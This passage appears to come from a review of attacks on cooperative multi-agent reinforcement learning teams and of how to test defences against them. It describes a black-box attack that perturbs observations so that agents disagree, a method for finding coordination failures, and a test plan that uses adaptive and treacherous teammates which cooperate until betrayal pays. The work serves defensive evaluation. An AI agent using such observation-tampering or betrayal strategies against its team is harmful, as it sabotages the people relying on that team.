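Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2025), in *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tested attackers that could not see the team's policies, actions or rewards. One attack learns to predict each agent's observations from those of its teammates, then slightly changes the observations so that they no longer match and the agents disagree about where things are. In some tasks, it needed only 1,000 steps of recorded observations. It made some foraging episodes almost four times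 as long, which matters when robots use energy or block a road while they work. The researchers attacked observations, not actions, and tested only ordinary MAPPO and QMIX teams. Their results provide no direct evidence about defended teams, but they suggest that keeping policies secret is not enough protection.

Gross, Betten and Spieker (2026), in *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, looked for failures that occur without any attacker. They counted an episode as a failure if its reward was more than two standard deviations below the team's own average. When episodes started from random positions, the ordinary Q-learning teams failed in at most 5.6% of them.

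Their method, DisQ, finds such failures faster by comparing the highest return that each agent expects from a starting position. Since the agents share a reward, their estimates should roughly agree, and a large disagreement suggests that the team may fail from that position. In one task, where a speaker guides a listener, an episode counted as a failure if its reward was low enough to fall in the lowest 5% under random testing. A search with DisQ found 1,008 failures in 4,444 episodes, while random testing found 1,250 in 25,000. DisQ didn't help in every task, and it needs a separate value estimate from each agent, which MAPPO-based methods such as BATPAL don't provide.

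Gross and colleagues did not test defended teams either. Their results are a useful baseline, because a team that sometimes fails without an attacker will also lose some attacked episodes for unrelated reasons.

### What a convincing evaluation would contain

The main test should be an adaptive attacker, trained several times against each member of the frozen team. If one training run has a 30% chance of finding a serious weakness, the chance of missing it is 70% with one run, 17% with five and 3% with ten. The experimenters should report the most damaging attacker as well as the average, and show that further training no longer makes that attacker stronger. They should then try attackers from other teams as a check.

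Evaluations should report results separately for each victim, because an average win rate of 72% could come from a team that wins 90% of its battles when any one of four members is hostile but none when the fifth is. Fifty battles per victim are too few, since a win rate near 50% would then have a standard error of seven percentage points. About 280 battles per victim would reduce it to three.

The attackers should also differ in their goals and timing. One might cooperate until betrayal is most valuable, while another might pursue an unrelated goal, like the warehouse intruder whose only goal is to film the shelves. Including a disabled teammate and one that acts randomly would show whether the team can handle ordinary faults. Designers who expect more than one traitor need to test for multiple traitors separately, because success against one does not guarantee success against two.

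Each method needs several separately trained defending teams, since thousands of battles with one team cannot show how much the results depend on luck in training. Researchers should tune every method with equal effort, using one group of attackers for tuning and another for the final test. Including a team that knows its attacker and has trained against it helps to distinguish a poor defence from an impossible task. The same teams should also play without an attacker, so that designers can weigh any protection against any loss in normal performance.
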